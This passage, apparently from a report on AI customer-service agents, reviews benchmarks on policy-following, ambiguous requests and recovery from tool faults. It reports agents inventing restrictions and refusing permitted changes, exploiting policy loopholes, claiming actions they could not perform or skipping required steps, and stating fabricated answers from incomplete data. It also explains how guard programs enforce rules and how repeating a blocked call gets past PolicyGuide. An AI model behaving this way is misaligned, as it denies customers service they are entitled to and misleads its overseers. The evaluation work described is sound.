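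The disagreement is over whether a policy consists of its wording or its writers' intent. In Anthropic's follow-up test, the researchers added that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. It had therefore not been ignoring the rules, and it followed their purpose once that purpose was written down. The original wording permitted the upgrade, so the zero the model received reflects the answer key more than the model's behavior. A company that deploys such an agent may still not discover the gaps in its policy until an agent has used them many times.

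### Policies with more than one reasonable reading

The airline case involved two clear rules that combined in an unforeseen way. Real policies also contain rules that are unclear in themselves. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from Amazon's published return policy. For example, the policy accepts items "in unused condition", but people could disagree about whether a pair of shoes is unused after the customer has tried them on at home.

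The researchers used GPT-4.1 to find unclear policy passages and had two experts check them. They then wrote 40 return requests whose outcome depends on how the agent reads one of these passages. The agent may give a full or partial refund, pay in gift-card credit, send a replacement, refuse, or pass the case to a human. Ten simulated customers with different personalities bring each request, making 400 scenarios. Because more than one outcome can be correct, the benchmark assesses how well the agent justifies its decision from the text of the policy.

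The four models tested (GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two open models) often decided identical cases differently. Each model was more consistent with itself than with the others, so the differences were not just random variation. Changing the model can therefore change how a company handles returns, even if its written policy stays the same.

The customer's personality also affected the result, with extraverted and neurotic customers getting more favourable outcomes than agreeable ones. This is hard to defend as an interpretation of the policy, because the researchers designed the requests so that personality would not affect which outcomes were reasonable.

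People found these cases difficult too. Two annotators who listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests disagreed substantially. When annotators scored conversations on a five-point scale, they gave the same score only 23% of the time, though their scores were within one point 72% of the time. The language model that judged the conversations identified the type of outcome correctly in 56% of test cases. Small differences between models' scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

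Human organisations have ways to deal with unclear rules, including discretion for front-line staff, referral to a superior, audits and precedent. Borkakoty and colleagues point out that an agent may have none of these. It then has to interpret the rule by itself, and may interpret the same rule differently another time.

### Blocking a single forbidden call

A company can enforce a clear rule with a program outside the model. ToolGuard, whose code Rabinovich and colleagues reused for their near-miss test, does this. IRMA instead reminds the agent of the relevant rules, so it still depends on the agent to apply them.

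The preparation happens before any customer calls. A language model reads the policy, works out which rules apply to which write tool, and writes a short Python function for each tool, along with tests for it. During a conversation, the system works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a write action, such as cancelling a reservation.
2. The program holds the call back and runs the function for that tool.
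3. The function looks up the facts it needs. For the 24-hour rule, it fetches the reservation and compares the booking time with the current time.
4. If the action satisfies the rules, the call goes through. Otherwise the program blocks it and tells the agent to revise its plan.

The function reads the record directly, so it catches a false claim about the booking time even if the agent has not looked up the time. It also returns the same result for the same input and needs no further call to a language model.

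The drawback is that the agent completes less useful work. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard on τ²-bench's airline tasks with GPT-5.4 as the agent. They divided the tasks into those where the agent must not make a forbidden change and those where it must complete a permitted one. They also tested their own system, PolicyGuide, and PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the whole conversation and checks each write action against a list. The table shows success on a single attempt.

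| System | Airline: forbidden changes | Airline: permitted changes | Telecom: forbidden changes | Telecom: permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent alone | 86.5% | 43.3% | 72.1% | 18.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% | 73.3% | 20.8% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 89.5% | 84.9% |

ToolGuard prevented most of the remaining forbidden changes but halved the agent's success on permitted ones, so overall success on a single attempt fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. The scores do not show whether the code blocked calls it should have allowed or the agent failed to recover after a justified block.

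However, the share of airline tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 46.0% to 52.0% with ToolGuard. For permitted changes, it stayed at 19.2% (5 of 26 tasks). ToolGuard thus made the agent's refusals more dependable but reduced its successes on permitted changes that it had completed only some of the time. An airline that cares most about preventing improper refunds might accept that trade, but its customers probably would not, since many of them would fail to get a change they are entitled to.

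PolicyGuard avoided this loss but hardly helped in telecom. A check on write actions comes too late there, because much of the policy concerns what the agent should do beforehand. The agent has to diagnose the fault, instruct the customer and verify the result, and it may do all this without any write action of its own. Kang and colleagues state formally that even an ideal checker can guarantee a valid procedure only if it runs at every point where the agent could first depart from that procedure.

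### Guiding the whole workflow

PolicyGuide therefore follows the conversation from the start. As with ToolGuard, the preparation happens in advance. A language model turns the policy into a flowchart-like graph in which each node is a step and each connection leads to a possible next step. A node may require a question from the agent, an answer from the customer, a lookup, a decision, or authorisation for a write action. Each node also includes the condition for completing it. Automatic checks test whether the agent can reach every node and whether the graph covers every write tool. The researchers then compared the graph with the policy by hand but did not edit the graph.

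In a conversation, a second language model, the verifier, does the following each time the customer writes:

1. It lists the requests that are still open, adding new ones and dropping those the customer has abandoned.
2. For each request, it starts from the saved position in the graph and moves forward through every step that the conversation shows to be complete. Facts count only if a tool result confirms them, whereas choices and consent count from the customer's own messages.
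3. It stops at the first incomplete step and writes an instruction for it.
4. The program saves the new position and shows the instruction to the agent before it replies.

If the agent attempts a write action that the graph does not yet authorise, the program removes the call and runs the verifier again. In Yusuf Rossi's case, a graph with a step for collecting all the items would have made the exchange tool unavailable at step 8, and the agent would have been instructed to ask what else he wanted to exchange.

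The share of tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 42% to 62% on average across the airline, retail and telecom domains. Nearly all of this gain came from telecom, where the share rose from 19.3% to 61.4%, and airline, where it rose from 46.0% to 62.0%. Retail barely changed, from 59.6% to 61.4%. This pattern suggests that guidance helps most with policies where the order of steps matters.

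Kang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time, using a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks. The unguided agent completed 25.0% of them on all four attempts. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt, without a verifier, raised this to 32.5%. A verifier that had only the ordinary policy text gave 35.0%, and the full system gave 67.5%. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the prompt lowered the score from 57.5% to 35.0%. A company that only rewrites its policy as a flowchart and puts it in the agent's prompt may therefore improve the agent's performance very little, or even make it worse.

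The guidance adds at least one call to a large model for every customer message. That model has to process the policy, the tool descriptions, the graph and the conversation before the agent can begin its reply. In these tests, the verifier was as large a model as the agent. The program can cache the part of the prompt that stays the same between calls, but the customer still has to wait for both models.

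PolicyGuide also blocks less than it seems to, because it intercepts only the first unauthorised write action after each customer message. An agent that ignores the instruction and immediately repeats the call gets through. The airline scores may reflect this difference. PolicyGuard prevented the forbidden change on all four attempts at every task, while PolicyGuide did so on 91.7% of tasks. Since the two systems do different jobs, a company could use guidance to help the agent finish its work and strictly block the few actions that would do serious damage. *HANDBOOK.md* also recommends putting hard controls outside the model, though neither paper reports a test of that combination.

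### Rules that resist translation into code

Some rules depend on information that the software does not have. Rabinovich and colleagues had to add two lookup tools to the airline domain because the existing tools could not supply facts that the policy required. Until a company makes such data available, neither the agent nor a guard can apply the rule properly.

Other rules depend on what people have said. A program can easily check a booking time, but someone or something has to interpret the conversation to decide whether a customer has agreed to a particular exchange and understood what it rules out. PolicyGuide leaves this to its verifier, so enforcement of these rules is only as reliable as a language model's interpretation. Rules about what the agent may say, such as a ban on revealing internal notes, pose a further difficulty because an ordinary message to the customer contains no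 write action to block. A guard would have to check every message before the agent sends it.

Code can enforce limits that apply across several steps, but not by checking each call in isolation. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval to refund more than $500 on an order, and an agent refunds $300 for one item and then $300 for another. Both calls pass a check that uses only the current amount. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this type of failure, in which a workflow violates a policy even though each step complies. The remedy is to move the check, add another one or give the existing one more of the history, depending on where the amount changes. In this example, the check would need the total refunded so far.

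The company has to decide how to handle vague words such as "unused" before anyone can write the code. It might define "unused" as "with the seal intact", which a warehouse worker can record and a program can check. This makes the outcome predictable but leaves some hard cases, such as the customer who broke the seal and found a defective product. Or the company can keep the vague word and send disputed returns to a human.

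Rules with a purpose behind them are the hardest to translate into checks. The airline could block Claude Opus 4.5's upgrade workaround by checking whether a ticket was originally basic economy. Cancelling and rebooking would need a separate check, as would any other workaround the airline hasn't thought of yet.

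## Acting on vague or incomplete requests

A clear policy doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood the request. Yusuf Rossi's agent had the exchange rules in its context, but it called the exchange tool before it had identified his second item. Requests like his are common. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label user behaviour in 1,000 real chatbot conversations. In 22.6% of them the user was difficult in some way, most often by leaving out something the model needed.

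### Four kinds of unclear request

| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified: information is missing | A driver says "Take me to Paris" and there are three routes | Look for a saved preference, and ask if there is none |
| Ambiguous: two or more reasonable readings | On a Monday, a customer asks to move a flight to "next Friday" | Ask which date |
| Contradictory: no action meets every condition | "Ship both items together, but send the lamp today and the desk next week" | Point out the conflict and let the customer choose |
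| Impossible with the tools at hand | The driver wants a route to Paris, but the route search is not available | Say so, and hand over if someone else can help |

A saved preference or an earlier message may settle either of the first two without the agent having to ask. No lookup can resolve a contradiction, because any action would break one of the customer's conditions. Whether a request is impossible depends on the agent's tools and data, so the agent can't tell from the customer's words alone. The tools can carry out a forbidden request, so only the policy rules it out. A request may also be clear when the rule that applies to it is vague, as with Amazon's "unused condition".

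### The "lost in conversation" experiment

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on incomplete requests. It tested models on the same task, given either all at once or piece by piece. It won a best-paper award at the ICLR machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

One of the tasks is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user mentions Jay's sister, his speed, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the speed and the target will answer 3 hours, and must abandon that answer when the user mentions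 the melting.

GPT-4o proposed how to split each instruction into pieces, and the researchers checked and edited the results by hand. They kept an instruction only if models did at least 80% as well on the pieces joined together as on the original. This left 600 instructions across six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, function calls, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents.

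In the split conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that fitted best as the next message. The model under test received no warning that information was missing. It could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer. The conversation ended only when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal, so a wrong early answer carried no penalty in itself.

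The main comparison has three conditions. "Full" gives the original instruction in one message, "Sharded" splits it across a conversation, and "Concat" lists all the pieces in one message. Concat is the control for wording. If a model does well on Concat but badly on Sharded, information lost in the splitting cannot be the cause. Fifteen models ran every instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

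The table shows averages over the 15 models, calculated from the published scores, for the four kinds of task that have a right or wrong answer.

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90.0% | 89.5% | 50.8% |
| Database queries | 87.6% | 80.9% | 35.6% |
| Arithmetic | 87.1% | 86.2% | 60.4% |
| Python functions | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

Laban and colleagues summarise the result in one place as a fall from about 90% to 65%, and in another as an average relative drop of 39%. These cannot be the same average, since a fall from 90 to 65 is a relative drop of only 28%. The scores for each task are a better guide. Scores on function calls, the task closest to an agent's work, fell by almost 40 percentage points. Strong models fell too, with Gemini 2.5 Pro going from 97.8% to 36.3% on function calls. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much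 overall as the others.

### Lost ability and lost consistency

A lower average can mean that a model no longer solves certain tasks at all, or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues took the ten scores for each instruction and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model averages 60% over ten tasks. If it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. Results for the split conversations were much closer to the second case. Compared with full instructions, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction.

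This measure exaggerates the contrast on tasks marked right or wrong. A model that solves a task in three runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score, 100, as one that solves it every time. A drop from ten successes to three therefore counts entirely as lost consistency. It is safer to conclude that the models could usually still solve the task in their best runs.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, did not fix the problem. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with full instructions but about 30 points in split conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word early on can change the rest of a conversation.

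### Four behaviours behind the drop

Laban and colleagues blame four habits, the first of which is answering too early. In the arithmetic and Python tasks, models averaged 30.9% when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4% when they gave it in the last fifth. In the other four kinds of task, models mostly attempted an answer on the first turn.

Models also kept patching their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Their answers grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from full instructions. In the summarising task, where the user supplied new documents each turn, models neglected the middle of the conversation. After eight turns, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% for the second and third turns.

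The fourth habit is writing too much. Longer replies went with lower scores in five of the six kinds of task, perhaps because they contain more of the model's own assumptions, which it later confuses with what the user said. The exception was function calls, where conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest, at 41.5%, and those with medium-length replies scored 54.2%. Advice to keep replies short may therefore not suit agents.

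These are correlations, and a hard problem might cause both an early guess and a wrong final answer. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* provides better evidence that a model's own replies do harm, since blanking them out raised scores on function calls. Two further conditions in the original experiment also support this. GPT-4o averaged 59.1% on four of the tasks in split conversations. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised this to 65.3%, and adding a last message that restated everything raised it to 76.6%. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when given the same list of pieces in a fresh conversation. In the last two cases the model had just read all the information in one place, so the 14-point difference must come mainly from what was already in the conversation.

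Splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused the drop in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But neither model did worse when translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because a new sentence does not change the translation of the earlier ones. Performance drops when a later message changes the right answer to an earlier one, as Rossi's thermostat did.

Most of the experiment's tasks were text generation. Even in the function-call tasks, the models only wrote the calls for scoring. They had no customer records to search and no policy to follow, and the simulated user always supplied everything in the end. The experiment shows that models are bad at combining information that arrives in pieces, but it is weaker evidence about whether an agent will ask before it changes a record. Unlike these models, an agent in live service often cannot replace a wrong call with a better one.

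### Do newer models still get lost?

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The improvement was greatest on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10–20%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) found that DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, still did much worse in split conversations. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret their incomplete messages, and proposes rewriting the conversation into one explicit instruction.

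Handa and Azad (2026) ran a larger test in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, using questions that take several facts to answer. They simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6-27B, and a search system fetched documents at every turn. When the question arrived in pieces, answers were 11.7% worse on average if the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% worse if it used only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47%.

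Some of this loss was unrelated to the conversation, because the search systems often found worse documents when the question was reworded as a list of clues, even in a single message. In other cases, the systems found the right documents but the model failed to combine them. An agent that looks things up also faces the search problem, since it has to base its search on the user's vague request.

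The loss is smaller than in the original experiment, but that may be because the questions had short answers and Handa and Azad counted the best answer given at any point in the conversation, not because models have improved. There is little sign of progress on the function-call tasks. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on some of these tasks with the usual simulated user. It scored 52.6%, close to the 2025 average of 50.8%. They did not run it with the full instructions for comparison, so it is unclear how much splitting the instructions lowered its score.

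Training can reduce the effect. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, measured drops of up to 65% and substantially reduced them by training models to keep a short running memory. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that five small models regained most of the lost accuracy after learning from the answers they gave when instructions were complete. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

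### Calling a tool before looking or asking

An agent with tools can deal with a gap in a request by looking up the missing information, asking the user, or guessing and acting. The ReAct loop doesn't require it to look up or ask before acting on a guess, because the model may call any tool on any pass.

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests how agents choose between the three. The agent is a voice assistant in a car, with 19 policy rules and 58 tools for functions such as navigation, charging, climate and email. The request is clear in 100 ordinary tasks and underspecified or ambiguous in 50 "disambiguation" tasks. In another 90, the request is impossible to fulfil because the researchers removed a tool, one of its parameters or part of its results.

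The disambiguation tasks come in two forms. In one, the driver asks for a new destination with several possible routes, and only the driver knows which one they want. In the other, the driver's saved preferences include "always wants the fastest route", so the agent should check them instead of asking. Under its instructions, the agent must try every lookup before asking. It fails the task if it asks for something it could have found. It also fails if it takes a wrong action and then corrects it, because a car that does something unexpected can distract the driver.

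| Model | Clear requests, all 3 attempts | Impossible requests, all 3 | Disambiguation, all 3 | Disambiguation, at least 1 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% | 46% |

All the models except GPT-4.1 reasoned before acting. None handled more than half of the disambiguation tasks correctly on all three attempts. The best models handled about two-thirds correctly at least once, so they could find the right approach but did not use it every time. There were only 50 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points and the differences between the top models mean little.

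Kirmayr and colleagues read through GPT-5's failures on disambiguation tasks it had solved rarely or inconsistently. In about 90% of these failures, the model acted before it had the information it needed. Sometimes it went ahead with its best guess, and sometimes it asked the driver a question that a lookup would have answered. Reasoning reduced other kinds of error but not this one.

The impossible requests led to a different kind of failure. GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done something it had no tool for, which accounted for about 40% of the failures examined. GPT-5 seldom did this, but in about 70% of its failures it did not mention a step it could not carry out. For example, one rule requires a weather check before the sunroof opens, so an agent without the weather tool should tell the driver that it cannot check. A skipped weather check is harder for the driver to notice than a sunroof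 that has not opened.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models on a wider range of difficult requests. For each of 234 tasks, they wrote a cooperative version and then altered it in six ways, such as dropping a necessary detail or adding a condition that conflicts with another. The five commercial models averaged 42.9% on the cooperative versions. The average fell to 23.5% when a detail was missing, 31.8% when the user mentioned a parameter that does not exist, and 33.7% when conditions conflicted. Changes of subject and rudeness did much less harm. The most common error was making a call in the wrong order, typically a write action before the lookup it depended on.

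These scores do not measure how well the agents ask for clarification. The researchers wrote the user's messages in advance, so the agent could not get new information by asking the user a question, and any missing detail had to be something the agent could infer from the conversation or the tools. Every version of a task also kept the same expected outcome, so an agent that correctly stopped to point out a contradiction would normally have failed.

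### When only the customer can look

An agent cannot look up some information itself, such as whether a customer's phone is in airplane mode. On τ²-bench's phone-support tasks, Barres and colleagues compared agents that had to guide a customer with agents that worked without one. Having to guide a customer lowered success by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1, to 34%, and by 25 points for o4-mini, to 42%.

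Besides not having to guide a customer, the agent working alone received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success. A customer may say only that mobile data has stopped working. The drops of 18 and 25 points therefore partly reflect the difficulty of working out what is wrong from an incomplete description. In a third version, the agent had to guide the customer but knew the correct sequence of tool calls in advance. This also raised success, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1, so finding the solution was itself a difficulty.

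Agents also did better with a customer described as a patient office administrator who is comfortable with a phone than with one described as a nervous retired librarian who shares information only when asked. They did no better with a customer given no personality than with the librarian.

These are 2025 models, and some newer ones do much better on the phone-support tasks. In tests by Xie and colleagues with the benchmark's usual customer, GLM-5.2 completed 95.1% of these tasks and Qwen3.7-Plus completed 94.4%.

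### Customers who make the agent fail

The usual simulated customer is unrealistically cooperative, so Xie and colleagues searched for less helpful ones. Their program starts with the ordinary customer. A language model reads conversations in which the agent struggled, then rewrites the customer's instructions to expose the weakness, for example by having the customer mention one item at a time. The program keeps a new version only if the agent does worse and the customer still pursues the real goal without inventing facts or withholding anything the agent asks for properly. The researchers then tested the version that hurt the agent's performance most on new tasks.

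They did this for seven agents in four domains, and success fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate on phone support dropped from 94.4% to 54.9%. Human annotators checked 150 of GPT-5.4's failed conversations. They judged that the customer had behaved fairly in 148 and identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143.

By comparing failed conversations with successful ones on the same task, the researchers described six ways in which GPT-5.4 went wrong:

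1. It believed a customer's vague description of a device without checking it.
2. It carried out a one-time action on one item before asking about the others.
3. It invented a rule that two requests could not be combined.
4. It dropped a conditional request when it could have checked the condition.
5. It assumed that it lacked a tool it actually had.
6. It took the first workable option, or changed a record it had not clearly identified, without considering the alternatives.

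The second is what happened to Yusuf Rossi two years later, with models several generations newer. The third occurred when a customer wanted to change both the delivery address and the laptop model on an order. The agent had every detail and the customer's approval, but it wrongly said that the policy allowed only one change. The same agent had made both changes for the ordinary customer.

In another case, a user wanted a program that describes the wind in words. The agent asked about units, thresholds and phrasing in a single message. The user answered only the part about units and said a simple phrase would do, so the agent made up its own thresholds. Asking about the thresholds again would have gotten the right ones, because the user had been instructed to answer a repeated question directly.

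The 22.9 points come from a search for the worst customer it could find, so they don't estimate the effect real customers would have on an agent. The result also depends on which model plays the customer. GPT-5.4 lost 25.3 points on phone support when GPT-5.4 itself played the customer, but under 5 when DeepSeek V4 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 followed the same instructions. The six failures are a useful list of things to test for, but nobody knows how often each occurs in live service.

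### When to ask

The agent needs some way to decide when a question is worth the customer's time. Let q be the chance that its best reading of the request is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. Acting at once has an expected cost of q × C. If the answer would settle the matter, asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask if

q × C > c

Suppose a customer whose order includes two jackets writes "please refund the jacket", and the agent is 90% sure which one she means. A wrong refund costs $40 to put right, and asking her takes time and patience worth 50 cents. Acting without asking has an expected cost of 0.1 × $40 = $4, which is more than 50 cents, so the agent should ask. It should act without asking only if it is more than 98.75% sure, because the expected cost of a mistake falls below 50 cents when the chance of error is under 0.50/40, or 1.25%.

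Now suppose she asks where her order is and has two open orders. The agent is only 60% sure which she means, but looking up the wrong one costs a cent. The expected cost of guessing is 0.4 × $0.01, or less than half a cent, so it should go ahead, and it may as well look up both. It should not ask, even though it is much less certain than it was about the jacket, because the harm a mistake would do matters more than the level of doubt. But opening a stranger's account by mistake is a breach of privacy, even if the agent changes nothing.

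A lookup can also replace the question. If it costs l and has a chance g of settling the matter, then looking first and asking only if necessary costs l + (1 − g) × c. This is less than c whenever

l < g × c

Given the figures above, a lookup is worth trying first if it has more than a 2% chance of settling the matter. This supports the CAR-bench instruction to try lookups before asking. The threshold is higher if lookups are slow. GPT-5 took 22.7 seconds per model call in those tests, and a driver approaching a junction might prefer a quick question.

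The rule assumes that the answer removes the doubt. If a chance q′ of a wrong reading would remain after the answer, the agent should ask only if (q − q′) × C > c. This is why Rossi's confirmation helped so little. The agent was already right about the keyboard, so his "yes" left the real risk unchanged.

The weak point is q, which the agent has to estimate. Laban and colleagues cite research in which language models showed little uncertainty when they interpreted underspecified sentences. An agent that does not notice a second reading will set q near zero and never ask. A company can avoid relying on q by using C alone and having the agent ask a fixed question before every action that cannot be undone. τ-bench's confirmation rule works like this, but the agent has to ask about the right thing. If the agent has already acted on the wrong reading, it is too late to ask and the agent has to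 recover, which the ReIn experiment in the next section tests.

### The objection that agents already ask too much

Telling agents to ask more often would not fix all of these failures, because some agents already ask when they should act. GPT-5 asked drivers about things it could have looked up. Yang and colleagues describe models that stopped early to wait for clarification when they could have worked out the missing detail, and that refused requests with unclear conditions. In three of the six failures that Xie and colleagues found, the agent also did too little. It invented a restriction, dropped a conditional request or overlooked an available tool. When it overlooked a tool, it sometimes asked the customer for help instead.

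Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the test by Yang and colleagues, nobody could answer the agent's questions, so both sensible and pointless questions led to failure. Kirmayr and colleagues count every avoidable question as an error, which is a strict standard for agents used outside a moving car. A customer at a desk would probably mind one unnecessary question less than a wrong refund.

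There is also evidence that models ask too few questions. Laban and colleagues cite a study of chat logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask a follow-up question. Those models were chatbots without tools, which often can get missing information only by asking the user. An agent with access to records has less need to ask, so a rate of questions that is too low for a chatbot could be too high for an agent.

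The same model can make both mistakes, as GPT-5 did in the car, so a general instruction to ask more or less would reduce one and increase the other. Tests of methods that make the agent ask first, such as the prompting method FACT, should count unnecessary questions as well as wrong actions. Otherwise, an agent that asks about everything would score best.

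## Recovering from errors in the middle of a task

An agent can avoid refunding the wrong jacket by asking which one the customer meant. Once it has refunded the wrong one, it has to recover, which normally takes four stages.

| Stage | What the agent has to do | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that something is wrong | A tool returns half of the sales records and the agent adds them up as if they were complete |
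| Diagnosing | Find the cause | A tool refuses a second exchange and the agent blames the delivery status, not its own first exchange |
| Repairing | Undo the damage or find another way | The agent repeats a request that the tool will always refuse |
| Checking | Confirm that the repair worked | The agent announces a corrected refund without looking up the order |

The second row is Yusuf Rossi's case.

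The errors come from four sources, and each makes a different stage difficult:

- **A tool reports an error**, such as a timeout. The message makes the problem easy to notice, so the difficulty lies in the repair.
- **A tool fails silently**, returning wrong or incomplete data in the usual format. The agent may never notice.
- **The agent made a mistake earlier.** It has to find a fault in a record that it wrote itself.
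- **The user corrects himself.** The earlier steps were right when the agent took them, and it now has to work out which ones to redo.

### The agent's own mistakes

*When to Intervene* measured how often agents repair their own mistakes, rather than ones planted by researchers. Two language models marked errors in records of agents doing desktop and web tasks, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks, out of 1,403 errors in total. The desktop and web agents used different models, and the web records had no screenshots to show whether a repair had worked, so the gap may have little to do with the tasks.

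Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. In one example, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the mistake one step later and needed three more to reopen the airline's site. Where the researchers could observe recognition, agents usually took about one step to notice an error. Correction times varied much more, and the slowest recovery took 78 steps.

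Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired only some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. These figures may understate the value of partial recovery, because a run needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, so that group probably contains harder tasks.

Stepping in at every error would often interrupt an agent that was already fixing the problem. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict from the most recent steps whether an agent would recover, and the program was right in about three-quarters of test cases. They did not test whether acting on its predictions helps.

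### Reported and silent tool faults

To study tool failures, researchers usually cause them on purpose. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put one fault into each of many runs on 24 tasks, using six models. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced error messages. In the fourth kind of fault, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20–60%.

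Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. They reacted to the three reported faults at almost identical rates, although the faults require different repairs. Agents evidently respond more to the error message than to the content of a result.

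Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than matched models without reasoning, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. Part of the difference in noticing may come from how Kraishan measured it. An agent that noticed a problem but did not write about it counted as having missed it.

A run counted as recovered if it reached the same final state as a run without a fault. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. When the agent received a wrong value without warning, the rate was 60.4%, but the measure misses some errors. An agent that repeats a wrong price to the customer leaves the database unchanged, so the run still counts as recovered.

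The ToolMaze benchmark adds a second distinction, between temporary and permanent faults. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 400 tasks, each with and without faults. An agent counted as recovering if it retried after a temporary fault, found another route around a permanent one, or stopped when no route existed. The table gives average recovery rates, partly calculated from the published gaps, for agents whose prompt warned that tools might fail.

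| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reports an error | 81% | 38% |
| Tool returns a plausible wrong result | 28% | 18% |

One retry would have fixed the temporary faults in either row, but agents retried far less often when no message prompted them to. The warning in the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success with silent temporary faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. Kraishan, by contrast, found no benefit from instructing two Claude models to check each result. The ToolMaze prompt also explained how to recover, which may account for the difference, though the models and tasks differed too.

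Larger models do not necessarily handle errors better. Among six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in task success without faults, but only 5 points in recovery. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two sizes of one model family and found that the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score when faults occurred. The study also found tentative signs that error handling in the surrounding program matters more than model size.

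### False answers from incomplete data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines what agents report after a fault. Four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each of which could be answered another way if a fault occurred. Across 2,100 runs with planned faults, the agents gave the correct answer in 45.6%, reported no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. DeepSeek-V4 stated wrong or unsupported answers least often, in 5.5% of its runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but stated wrong or unsupported ones in 19.0% of its runs.

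In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Incomplete data led to false answers in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. That figure is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with incomplete data, the fault happened to change nothing. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents seldom found the right answer (6.6%), but they usually admitted that they hadn't (78.1%).

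The researchers then kept the faulty call the same and varied only what it returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal, so the content of the result was one cause of false answers. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised false answers from 17.3% to 25.6% without changing the share of correct answers. Thinking before acting apparently gives an agent a chance to doubt a result, even if it doesn't help the agent find a better one.

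These false answers may not all be the agent's fault. By the standard set out earlier, an agent that correctly adds up the rows it received has made no error if nothing suggested that rows were missing and it had no way to check. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited real scientific tools and traced many silent failures to interfaces that exposed only part of the underlying data. Such a tool could return the total number of rows along with the data, so that the agent could check whether any were missing.

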